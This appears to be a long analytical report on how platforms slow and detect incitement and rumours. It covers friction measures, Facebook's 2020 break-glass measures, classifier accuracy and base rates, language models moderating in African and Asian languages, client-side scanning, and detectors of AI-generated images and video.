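| TikTok: unverified content | People sharing a video that fact-checkers could not confirm | 24% less sharing | Classification |
| Twitter: reconsider a reply | People whose reply software judged offensive | 6% fewer offensive tweets | Classification |
| Pennycook and Rand: think about accuracy | Participants in surveys | 10% lower intention to share false headlines | Friction |

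A 20% fall in sharing, like a forwarding cap, would stop some moderately popular messages but only slow the most contagious ones.

The effect on incitement could easily be smaller. A picture of a dead child has no article for people to open. The genuine mob videos that circulated in Tripura would have passed any test of accuracy. Prompts work best on people who share carelessly, but a parent who forwards a kidnapping warning may have thought about it and decided that the neighbours need to know. A prompt saying that police have found no kidnappings in the district might work better, but somebody would first have to recognise the rumour.

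### Break-glass measures in 2020

Facebook used friction and classification together when it expected trouble around the 2020 election. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a draft by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack, counts 63 emergency, or "break-glass", measures and gives dates for some of them.

| Measure | What set it off | Type | Started | First ended |
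|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave new groups out of recommendations | The group was less than 21 days old | Friction | 4 October | Kept |
| Virality circuit breaker | The link came from a new or unknown website | Mostly friction | 9 October | 10 December |
| Proportional demotion | Software suspected hate speech or incitement | Classification | 20 October | 3 December |
| Freeze comments in a group | Many comments were hateful or violent | Classification | October | 1 December |
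| Demote claims of voter fraud | The post contained certain keywords | Classification | 5 November | 30 November |
| Demote repeat sharers of misinformation | Fact-checkers had rejected several of the user's recent posts | Classification | 5 November | 3 December |

A virality circuit breaker interrupts a sudden surge in sharing before anyone has found its cause. Facebook's version stopped the feed from boosting links to unfamiliar websites that might contain misinformation. In late October, the company made the breaker more sensitive by lowering its threshold from "100x" to "25x".

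Proportional demotion is a clever way to use a classifier whose results are often uncertain. The feed reduced a post's reach by the estimated probability that it broke the rules, so a 5% chance led to a 5% reduction and an 80% chance led to an 80% reduction.

Suppose the software correctly estimates that each of 100 posts has a 20% chance of being incitement, so 20 of them are harmful. A filter that acts only on posts rated at least 50% likely to be incitement misses all 20. Proportional demotion cuts the views of all 100 posts by a fifth, which prevents a fifth of the harmful exposure but also shrinks the audience of the 80 harmless posts. The method gives up precision to gain recall, and spreads the lost views so thinly that most users would never notice.

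Facebook combined this with a simpler rule. From 5 November, it halved the reach of posts that its software rated at least 50% likely to be hate speech. In December, it made the rule permanent but raised the threshold to 70%.

By some counts, violence and incitement on Facebook rose by as much as 45% after the vote. Both had returned to their earlier level by early December, and the company began switching the measures off. According to the committee's draft, at least 34 of the 63 measures ended after 8 December. Staff turned three off too early by mistake, then decided not to restart them because the error was "not likely to be obvious". After a mob stormed the Capitol on 6 January, Facebook brought many of the measures back.

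Facebook's decision to relax the friction shows a general weakness of temporary measures, which is that a fall in incitement doesn't show whether they are still needed. If the friction caused the fall, low numbers are a poor reason to remove it, but if people have calmed down, keeping it only slows harmless posts. Facebook could have found out which was true by first lifting each measure for a few randomly chosen users. Instead, it reduced several measures for progressively more people over about ten days, finishing a month before an important deadline in the transfer of power.

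Leaving the measures on might not have prevented the attack. The committee's staff thought poor and inconsistent moderation had contributed more to it than recommendation algorithms. Facebook acted against 43 of the 321 "Stop the Steal" groups that appeared on the platform by the end of November. Limits on invitations did not stop the groups either. Michigan Public reported that Facebook let each member invite 100 people a day, then 30, but that "super-inviters" who made up 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations.

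### A billion posts before and after the election

The largest study of the period is *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). The team, which included Meta employees, examined about 1.02 billion posts that American adults had reshared at least once between July 2020 and January 2021. It had detailed data on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, which accounted for just over half of all views. For about 114,000 of these, fact-checkers had rated either the post itself or another with the same content as false.

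False posts spread more slowly than others, and in longer, narrower chains. Ordinary users started 89% of these chains, and fewer than 1% of users were responsible for most of the misinformation. González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's rules helped cause this pattern. Pages and groups that repeatedly posted misinformation lost reach, but individual users did not, so misinformation could still spread from person to person. Depth demotion therefore most affects the kind of false posts that were most worth slowing.

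Between July and the beginning of December, the number of large cascades fell by about 30% for all posts, 70% for political posts and 90% for misinformation. Daily views of large misinformation cascades dropped from about 50 million in July to nearly zero just before election day, jumped the day after the vote and then fell again. In December, as Facebook withdrew its emergency measures, the number of large misinformation cascades rose about tenfold.

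Interest in politics ought to rise before an election, and there was no obvious reason for misinformation to become so popular again in mid-December. González-Bailón and colleagues conclude that the simplest explanation for this pattern is that Facebook moderated more as the election approached and less afterwards. They also suspect that the measures targeted person-to-person spread, because cascades started by individual users fell particularly sharply at the peak of the emergency.

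The study cannot show how much of the decline was due to friction. The decline began in July, but the researchers date the first intensive period of emergency measures from 9 October, so something else must explain the early part. Facebook then introduced many changes within a few weeks and adjusted them while they were running. A post about electoral fraud might have lost reach because its link came from an unfamiliar website, because it contained a keyword, because its author had shared falsehoods before, or for all of these reasons. The academics on the team asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not receive them.

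The researchers compare their reasoning to asking whether Mr Smith would be alive if nobody had pushed him off a skyscraper, a question that needs no randomised trial. The comparison works for Facebook's 63 changes as a whole, though less well than the researchers suggest, because nobody knows how much misinformation people would have posted without them. It does not help anyone choose between friction and classification, because it does not separate the effects of individual changes.

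The study counted as misinformation only content that fact-checkers had rated false. Facebook demoted posts after such a rating, so unrated rumours may have spread differently. The study also published trends for false claims and political posts, but none specifically for incitement.

Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, studied 130,448 widely shared links from 2017 to 2022 and found that, for the same number of shares, links with very partisan audiences got fewer views than others. The gap doubled during the break-glass period, when reliable news sources also gained more views. This timing suggests that Facebook's changes to ranking were responsible. Partisans sharing with people who have already seen the link could also cause a gap, but that gap should be fairly stable. The finding does not isolate the effect of friction, since several of the emergency measures relied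 on assessments of source quality.

### The dispute over the experiments

The emergency measures also complicate the experiments run at the same time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticised a companion to the reshare study, also led by Andrew Guess. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, that experiment gave some users a chronological feed and others Facebook's usual ranking. The usual feed contained 40.9% less material from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one, so Facebook's algorithm appeared to protect users from misinformation.

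But during those months, the usual feed was affected by temporary measures that Facebook later withdrew. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. A considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage could therefore have come from those measures.

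The critics acknowledged that the dates did not match exactly and that the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. The original paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. The warning is a fair defence of the paper's measurements, but a reader who did not know about the break-glass measures would have had little reason to think it applied to Facebook's own feed at other times.

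The same problem probably affects the experiment that removed reshares, although the criticism was not aimed at it. If Facebook was already suppressing harmful reshares for the control group, removing the rest would have made less difference than it would in an ordinary month. The measured effect on exposure to untrustworthy sources may therefore be too small. It is unknown whether attitudes would have changed in a less heavily managed feed.

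Both sides' figures imply that a platform can change the amount of unreliable material in people's feeds within weeks, which is encouraging for friction. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a platform does so when there is no emergency.

### Several weak measures at once

Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to study effects that were mixed together in the real events. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, they fitted a contagion model to 10.5 million tweets about false stories from the 2020 election, then added measures such as prompts, circuit breakers, post removal and bans on repeat offenders, separately and in combination. They found that commonly proposed measures were unlikely to be effective alone, but that a combination of moderate ones could substantially reduce misinformation.

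The effects of slowing reshares and detecting content multiply. In a hypothetical example, a rumour has a reproduction number of 1.5. A prompt reduces sharing by 10%, depth demotion reduces the audience by 25%, and a classifier that recognises some copies removes another 10%.

| Measures in use | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 1.50 |
| Prompt only | 1.35 |
| Depth demotion only | 1.13 |
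| Classifier only | 1.35 |
| All of them | 0.91 |

No single measure stops the rumour from growing, but all of them together make it fade. This assumes the measures work independently. If the prompt and the demotion both mainly affect casual sharers, while determined ones keep sharing, the combined effect will be smaller. Bak-Coleman's model also describes American Twitter users during an election, and nobody has tested the combination in a town where a lynching seems likely.

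Meta's stated policy is to combine measures in this way. *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk*, updated in December 2022, says the company may demote posts that come close to breaking its rules, slow widely shared posts of every kind, and lower the number of times people can forward a message on Messenger. Meta admits that these steps can also hold back useful information and posts that its software has misjudged. It promises to end them when its indicators return to normal, the approach it took in December 2020.

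### What regulators ask for in a crisis

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators some power over such decisions. Under Article 36, the European Commission can require very large platforms to act during a crisis if a board of national regulators recommends it. A crisis means extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The platforms must assess whether their services are contributing to the threat, take proportionate measures and report on the results. The requirement can last up to three months and can be extended by up to three more.

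The law lets the platform choose its measures, so a company could comply with friction, classification or both. This flexibility is sensible because little is known about their separate effects. But the procedure suits a war or a long series of riots better than a rumour that may produce a crowd by the evening. In the first hours, the response depends on what the platform has already prepared.

British rules may deal with that preparation more directly. In June 2025, after the Southport riots, the regulator Ofcom proposed that platforms should plan for sudden increases in illegal content during a crisis, and should keep posts that show signs they may be illegal out of recommendations until a moderator has checked them. Because this delay would depend on classification, it would help only with posts that the system flags as possibly illegal. The system probably would not have flagged posts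 repeating the false name that spread after the Southport murders.

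## Classifying incitement by what it says

A platform can hold back a suspicious post only after software or a person has picked it out. Large platforms find these posts in several ways at once, from matching copies of a known video to asking a reviewer who knows the town where a message is spreading. Software has become much better at working out what a message means, but whether the message incites violence also depends on facts it leaves out. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages at all.

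### From matching copies to applying a written rule

The simplest method is hash matching. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and some kinds barely change when a user shrinks or compresses a picture. The platform compares the hash of each upload with the hashes of material that moderators have already judged to be incitement, and can block a match before anyone sees it. The method doesn't depend on the language of the material, but a person has to find and judge the first copy.

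To train a classifier, people label thousands of examples as incitement or not, and the software learns which patterns go with each label. The classifier then scores every new post, and the platform chooses the score at which it will act. Kissane quotes an internal Facebook memo that describes buying labels for 100,000 posts, training a classifier and letting it delete posts at 95% precision. According to the memo, this approach would never "make much of a dent".

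A large language model can work from the written policy instead. The platform gives it the rule, the post and perhaps the conversation around it, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. Staff can change the policy by editing the instructions, without collecting new labels. Each judgement takes more computing, however, so the model is better saved for doubtful cases. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was already using such models to clear harmless posts out of its reviewers' queues.

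User reports draw on local knowledge, but a message is reported only if someone who sees it objects. *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021) describes American political groups whose leaders threatened to ban anyone who reported a post. Human reviewers can look up a name or a place, but they are slow and far too few to read everything.

| Method | What it needs | How soon it can act | What it tends to miss |
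|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | An earlier copy that someone has judged | Before the post appears | Anything new |
| Trained classifier | Thousands of labelled examples, ideally in each language | Usually within a second or so | New events, names and slang |
| Language model with a written policy | A clear rule, the context and more computing | Usually within seconds | Facts that nobody gives it |
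| User report | A reader who objects | Minutes, days or never | Groups whose members agree |
| Human review | Someone who knows the language and the place | Often hours | Most posts, because of the volume |

### The same words in two towns

The message "They're at the bus stand, come quickly" could be about relatives who have arrived early. Sent with a photograph of two strangers in a town that is expecting child kidnappers, it could get the strangers killed. The sentence contains no threat, insult or false statement, and a classifier that processes only the text has to give it the same score in both cases.

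Meta says in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that it removes language that incites serious violence, and tries to use context to separate casual remarks from credible threats. Sometimes the context is on the same page. Horwitz quotes the comment "Maybe a bullet would do her good", which appeared under a post about the congresswoman Ilhan Omar. The comment doesn't name anyone, so software has to read the post above it to know that there is a target.

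Other context is much harder to supply. The Hausa word "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, as Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) found while collecting hateful posts in 15 African languages for *AfriHate*. A platform might guess the right meaning from the user's location, but it is less likely to know that a stranger was beaten in the next village that morning.

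People disagree about these judgements too. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *AfriHate*, native speakers reached 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and 0.63 for Amharic, but only 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya. A classifier learns from the majority's answers, so where labellers often disagree, it has no clear standard to learn.

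### Fear speech that hate-speech tools missed

The Indian study by Saha and colleagues shows that older tools did badly on messages that frighten people without insulting anyone. The researchers joined more than 5,000 public political WhatsApp groups and collected 2.7 million text messages between August 2018 and August 2019. They kept the messages in Hindi and English, removed spam and picked out posts that mentioned Muslims. Three students labelled each post in a sample.

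Of 4,782 different posts, 1,142 were fear speech. Including near-identical copies, the groups contained 7,845 fear-speech posts from almost 3,000 users. Fear-speech messages reached more groups, on average, than the other posts about Muslims and circulated for longer. The labellers also found the task hard, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.36.

Saha and colleagues then tested two existing tools, a list of hateful words taken from mixed Hindi and English posts and a trained hate-speech model. They measured both by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each class, harmful and harmless, and averages the two. Out of a maximum of 1, the word list scored 0.53 and the model 0.49. A program that labelled all 4,782 posts harmless would score about 0.43.

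One reason is that fear speech can sound polite. Perspective, a widely used program that rates how toxic a text is, gave the fear speech an average score of 0.48, close to its average for the harmless posts. Hateful posts about Muslims from another dataset averaged 0.57.

Training new models on the labelled posts improved the results, but they were still unreliable. The best model reached a macro F1 of 0.71 and a precision of 0.51, so about half of the posts it flagged were not fear speech. Its accuracy was 76%, the same as if it had labelled every post as not fear speech. Some of its mistakes came from relying on common words unrelated to fear. In others, it detected that a post was about Muslims but failed to detect that it was meant to frighten. The model flagged about 18,000 posts in the wider collection, but the researchers didn't analyse them because they didn't trust the result enough.

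Precision would have been even lower in ordinary chats, because nearly a quarter of the labelled posts were fear speech, which is surely far more than in a typical family group. But these models are now very old. A current language model would probably do much better, and researchers could test this because the dataset is public.

### How Facebook could claim 90% and remove 5%

Facebook's own figures from 2021 appear to contradict each other. In August, its vice-president of integrity, Guy Rosen, reported a "proactive rate" of over 90% for most types of banned content (Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*). According to memos that Frances Haugen disclosed that year, the company removed only 3 to 5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

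Both can be true because they are percentages of different things. The proactive rate is the share of *removed* posts that Facebook found before a user reported them. The internal estimates measure recall, the share of *all* violating posts that Facebook removed. In Kissane's example, users post 2,000 hateful messages. At the most generous estimate, Facebook removes 100 of them, 95 found by software and 5 by users. The proactive rate is 95%, but 1,900 messages stay up. At 0.6%, Facebook would remove 12 of 2,000 inciting messages.

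Several news outlets mistakenly reported the 95% figure as the share of all hate speech that Facebook caught. According to another memo, Facebook removed about 2% of hate speech and was unlikely to exceed 10 to 20% in the near future without a major change of strategy. In Afghanistan, it acted on 0.23% of hate speech.

Language explains only part of this. According to Horwitz, an internal presentation in August 2020 described an American group of 58,000 members with "enthusiastic calls for violence every day". Staff sent executives daily examples of obvious violations, in English and in the company's home country, that its systems had missed.

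The 0.6% is still a rough estimate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022) reports that the company acted on 19.3 million items of violence and incitement in three months. If that were 0.6% of the total, people would have posted about 3.2 billion such items. That seems too many, so either enforcement had improved by then or the internal estimate used a much broader definition.

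The company prefers to measure prevalence, the share of all content views that go to banned material. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, credited better technology and changes to the feed with more than halving the prevalence of hate speech in a year. In the second quarter of 2022, content involving violence and incitement accounted for 0.03% of views. A post that nobody sees does little harm, so prevalence is a sensible measure of what most users see. But it is a poor guide to danger in one place, because the worldwide average can stay at 0.03% while users in a single district see many calls to catch kidnappers.

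### Nine thousand hits and a million false alarms

Incitement is so rare that even a very accurate classifier would mostly flag harmless messages. Suppose people send a billion messages, and 10,000 of them incite violence. A classifier that finds 90% of the inciting messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 9,000 inciting messages and about a million harmless ones.

| | Inciting messages | Harmless messages |
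|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 998,990,010 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If each flag took a minute to review, checking them all would take about 2,100 people an eight-hour day. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one harmless message in 111,000.

A platform can improve these numbers in several ways, each with a drawback. It can act only on posts with very high scores, but then it misses more incitement. Facebook required 95% precision, which probably helps to explain why it removed so little. A platform can also demote doubtful posts instead of deleting them, as Facebook did before the 2020 election.

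A second check is more promising. If a slower language model reviewed the million flags, removed 99% of the mistakes and kept 90% of the correct ones, 8,100 inciting messages and about 10,000 harmless ones would remain, few enough for human reviewers to handle. But this assumes that the two systems make different mistakes, and both lack local context such as the beating in the next village.

The platform could also check only the kinds of messages in which incitement is more common. About 1% of WhatsApp messages in India carry the "forwarded many times" mark. If half of the inciting messages were among them, a classifier that could read only those would flag 4,500 messages correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, a precision of 31%. But it would miss more than half of the incitement, and would find the rest only after it had been forwarded several times.

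### Language models in Amharic, Burmese and Hindi

The best recent comparison for Ethiopia comes from Muhammad and colleagues, whose dataset contains Twitter posts in 15 languages from 2012 to 2023. Native speakers labelled each post as hateful, abusive or neutral. The researchers trained one model on labelled posts in all 15 languages, and also gave several language models written definitions of each category. Of these language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o performed best. The scores are macro F1, out of 100.

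| Language | Model trained on the labelled posts | GPT-4o with definitions only | GPT-4o with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 91 | 74 | 85 |
| Oromo | 78 | 60 | 72 |
| Tigrinya | 78 | 46 | 60 |
| Amharic | 75 | 62 | 68 |
| Somali | 72 | 63 | 66 |

The smaller model trained on local examples did better than GPT-4o in all five languages. The difference was largest in Tigrinya, the main language of the region at the centre of Ethiopia's recent war. GPT-4o did much better when given twenty examples, which suggests that a platform could prepare for a crisis by collecting a small number of them.

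These scores come from samples with an unusually high share of hate speech. It made up about 45% of the Amharic posts, so precision would fall sharply on an ordinary feed. The scores also measure detection of hate speech, which is different from incitement. Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, and that a native or near-native speaker should be involved.

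Language models have improved quickly since GPT-4o came out in 2024. In *BURMESE-SAN*, Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven tasks in Burmese, including detecting hateful posts. GPT-4o scored 52 out of 100 overall, GPT-5 scored 66 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72. Newer models probably do better still. But the overall score also covers translation, summaries and reasoning, so it mainly measures general ability in Burmese. The test also leaves out dialects such as Rakhine, which is spoken in the state where the army attacked the Rohingya.

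The evidence for Hindi is thinner. *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that a language model with carefully worded instructions matched or beat older neural networks in Bengali and Hindi, but those networks were a weak comparison by 2025. There seem to be few recent tests of incitement detection for Sinhala, Sri Lanka's main language, or for Hindi mixed with English. Mixed text can also cause errors before classification starts. Muhammad and colleagues found that ordinary software often misidentified the language of African posts, partly because users switch languages and alphabets, so they trained their own language identification tool.

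The remaining weakness is as much cultural as grammatical. *Mod-Guide* (2026), a study of speech about Indigenous and religious minorities, notes that multilingual models have shown promising results on explicit hate but often struggle with culturally coded insults. To address this, it lets the model look up material written by members of the minority before it answers. A platform could do the same with a list of local rumours, if someone kept it up to date.

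In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta said that its newer AI systems covered the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and understood regional code words better. Covering a language doesn't guarantee accuracy in it, and Meta gave early results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation but none for incitement.

### Pictures, video and speech

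A platform can judge a video by transcribing the speech, reading any on-screen text and examining selected frames. Some newer models take in sound and images directly. Either way, the system has to combine what it finds, because the parts may not look like incitement separately. In the Rainpada video, the photographs of dead children could have come from a news report, and the voiceover from a safety campaign.

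Errors compound when a system works in steps. If transcription kept the crucial phrase in 80% of videos, and a text classifier caught 70% of those, the system would catch 56% overall. These rates are invented because there appear to be no published figures for inciting video in Hindi, Amharic or Burmese.

A known video is easier to detect. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them blocked at upload. It found more than 800 visually different versions, and matched the soundtrack to catch some that its image software had missed. But its systems did not recognise the original broadcast, and the first user report came 29 minutes after it began. Hash matching stopped much of the later spread, but it could not catch the original because there was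 no earlier copy to match.

Images can incite violence without any words that a filter would detect. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled that Meta should have removed three posts from the riots after the Southport murders. Two of them used pictures that were probably AI-generated. One showed a giant in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men and gave a time and place to gather. Automated tools had left all three up. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Lebanon, says Meta needs better guidance on incitement in images, among other improvements.

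### Meta's retreat from automatic removal

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove less content. It kept searching automatically for illegal material and the most serious violations, but would rely more on user reports for less serious ones. It switched off some error-prone systems and raised the confidence threshold for removal in others. Its stated reason was that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

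Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). It had acted on 13.5 million in the second quarter of 2022. Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while the prevalence of most kinds of banned content had barely changed.

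Meta has since repeated that prevalence is steady "across most problem areas" in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and in similar words in later reports. The exceptions matter more when the reports are compared, because violent and graphic content, a category for bloody footage rather than incitement, was repeatedly one of them.

| Period | Share of removals that were correct | Share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content |
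|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Roughly 80–90% | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | No worldwide figure | About 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About the same, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

The share of views roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta first attributed the rise to more sharing of such material and its own efforts to make fewer mistakes, then to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events. All of these explanations may be true, but they make it impossible to say how much of the increase came from weaker enforcement. The 2026 figure may also not be fully comparable with the earlier ones, because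 Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the company's next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence.

None of these reports lists violence and incitement as an exception, so the measured prevalence of such content probably changed little, which is mildly reassuring. But the precision figures cover many kinds of content together, and a system can be accurate on nudity and fake celebrities while doing badly on threats. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes checking samples of removed posts. This method cannot reveal what the company failed to remove, and Meta still publishes no estimate of recall.

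SMEX also points out that the reports do not show whether users behaved differently or Meta enforced its rules less. Engadget notes that Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. A post that became acceptable in January 2025 no longer counts towards prevalence, however many people see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an outside campaign group, found much worse results when it examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at members of the US Congress. It counted 1,800 violent threats in the six months before the changes and 7,600 in the six months after (ASIS International, 2026). Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025 (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026).

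The two claims are compatible, because a few thousand comments are too few to show up in a worldwide average. The cause of the rise is harder to establish. The researchers point to Meta's looser rules combined with greater exposure to political content, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. A new president also took office in the same month as the changes. A similar count on another platform would have helped separate these explanations.

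Relying on user reports also works only if the company acts on them. In early 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News (2026). The League chose the examples, and Meta might dispute some, but 7% would be a good result only if nearly all the reports were wrong.

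Official orders do little to fill the gap. Meta's (2025) EU-required transparency report lists 1,965 orders from European authorities about content on Facebook, of which only 92 concerned violence and incitement.

### Scanning messages on the phone

All these methods work only if somebody can read the message. Because WhatsApp chats are end-to-end encrypted, the company has only user reports and unencrypted information such as group names and profile pictures. When a user reports a chat, WhatsApp receives its most recent messages, which a language model could then judge. But members of a village group are unlikely to report a rumour they all believe.

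The alternative is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Saha and colleagues suggest using a classifier this way, but say it would need to become more accurate and small enough to run on a smartphone. A simpler version would store hashes of known videos on the phone and check for matches.

The argument for hashes is that old material causes much of the harm. Researchers who studied public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India found that people kept sharing images after fact-checkers had debunked them. A phone that recognised the Rainpada video could have shown a warning beside it without sending a report to WhatsApp or anyone else. People would have seen the warning during the weeks when the rumour was spreading, and a mistaken warning would have annoyed the user only briefly.

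The main objection is that once every phone can compare private messages with a secret list, a government can demand additions to the list and the names of people whose messages matched. An official who regards the Babri Masjid comparison in Ujjain as incitement, for example, could demand that it be added. Security researchers raised this objection in 2021, when Apple announced a plan to check iPhone photos for known images of child abuse before users uploaded them, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. The objection is stronger for incitement, which is harder to define than images of child abuse and illegal in fewer countries.

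A classifier would be worse than a list because it would also make mistakes about messages that nobody had ever judged. If phones reported the messages it flagged to the company, the false alarms in the earlier example would expose up to a million private messages to strangers for every billion sent. Small models are also weak in the relevant languages. In the Burmese test, models with about four billion parameters, roughly what a good phone can run, scored between 19 and 35, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72. Many people in Myanmar or rural India do not own a phone that can run models of this size.

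The most defensible version is therefore quite limited. It would use a public list of videos judged by independent reviewers, show a warning on the phone, and report nothing. Even this would require trusting the company and the government not to change it. It could have helped against the recycled kidnapping videos, but the clip of the red car in Murki was new and would not have been on any list.

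## Detecting that material was made by AI

Detecting whether AI made a video depends on how the file was produced, so unlike recognising incitement, it doesn't require knowing what "Aboki" means in a particular town or whether people there are expecting kidnappers. Some detectors are almost perfect on laboratory test sets but do far worse on pictures and videos that people have already shared. Watermarks and provenance records are more trustworthy, but many files lack them, and platforms often fail to act on them when they are present.

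### What each method can prove

A trained detector looks for traces that generators leave in their output. Some detectors examine fine patterns in the pixels, some compare movement between frames, and others use a multimodal model, which handles pictures as well as text, to look for visible mistakes such as garbled signs. The detector then scores how much the file resembles AI output. This is the only method that can work without help from the company behind the generator.

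A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator adds as it makes the material. In an image it consists of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text it is a slight preference for some words over others, which software with the right key can recognise. A message such as "They're at the bus stand, come quickly" is too short for the software to detect the pattern. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) names Google's SynthID as one of the earlier watermarking systems.

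A provenance record is a signed statement attached to a file, listing the tool that made the file and any later edits that the editing software declared. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it. Altering the record breaks the signature, but a screenshot creates a new file with no record.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
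|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | The file resembles AI output, with some chance of error | Very little, if the generator is new or the file is compressed |
| Watermark | A particular company's system probably made or altered the file | Only that the software found no mark it could read |
| Provenance record | Who signed the file and what they declared about it | Nothing, since most cameras and many AI tools add no record |

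The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) finds that the techniques nobody can forge are easy to remove. It recommends combining a watermark with a signed record, though it notes that the combination does not fully overcome the weaknesses of either.

### Detectors on images from real news events

Most test sets contain images taken straight from image generators. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as supposed evidence of public events. They included an image only if a creator's admission, an original photograph, a visible mark or a published investigation showed that AI was involved. They tested 24 detectors on these images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

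The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of AI images a detector catches and the share of genuine photographs it accepts. Guessing gives 50%. The ten detectors built to examine pixels averaged 58%. General-purpose multimodal models averaged 73%, and the best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79%. It caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs.

The general-purpose models did better partly because they could draw on general knowledge. One of them rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such knowledge is much less likely to help with a fire in a village that few people have written about. The models also relied on clues around the picture. When cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim from 12 posts, the share the models caught fell by an average of 45 percentage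 points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have seen the circulating images before, which would make the scores too high.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors correctly classified both the edited picture and the original. An edit that put a knife in a real man's hand could be just as hard to detect and much more dangerous.

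### New generators and repeated compression

In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured two separate problems with video detectors. Their 10,000 videos include crime, disaster and war footage. They put every clip through up to 20 rounds of simulated reposting, using compression settings they had measured on WhatsApp, TikTok, X and other platforms. Compression saves space by discarding fine detail that viewers barely notice, but many detectors look for traces of AI in that detail.

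When limited to wrongly flagging 1% of genuine videos, the best of the 18 detectors tested caught 14% of the fakes. At that setting, a platform that screened a million genuine videos would wrongly flag 10,000 of them and still miss about six out of seven fakes. Looser settings catch more fakes but wrongly flag too many genuine videos. The detector with the best overall ranking caught 74% of the fakes at its normal setting, but it also flagged 44% of the genuine videos.

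Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested a particularly relevant kind of fake. They had nine generators continue the scene from the first frame of real crisis footage, so the videos showed invented events in real places. The table shows how scores fell in the recent tests. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

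| Test | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: PE-518, an image detector | From eight earlier test sets to circulating images | 95% balanced accuracy | 61% |
| Liu, Luan and colleagues: Skyra-RL | New generators and subjects, no added compression | AUC 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Liu, Luan and colleagues: WaveRep | Five rounds of compression | AUC 0.93 | About 0.5 |
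| Liang and colleagues: seven traditional detectors | From public test sets to crisis videos | AUC 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Liang and colleagues: models trained to detect AI video | Simulated sharing on social media | 46% of fakes caught | 1.4% |

The last row matters most for a rumour, because a forwarded video tends to reach a fact-checker after many people have shared it. By then the detector may be almost useless. Training the detector on compressed videos should recover some of the lost accuracy, but it can't restore detail that compression has erased.

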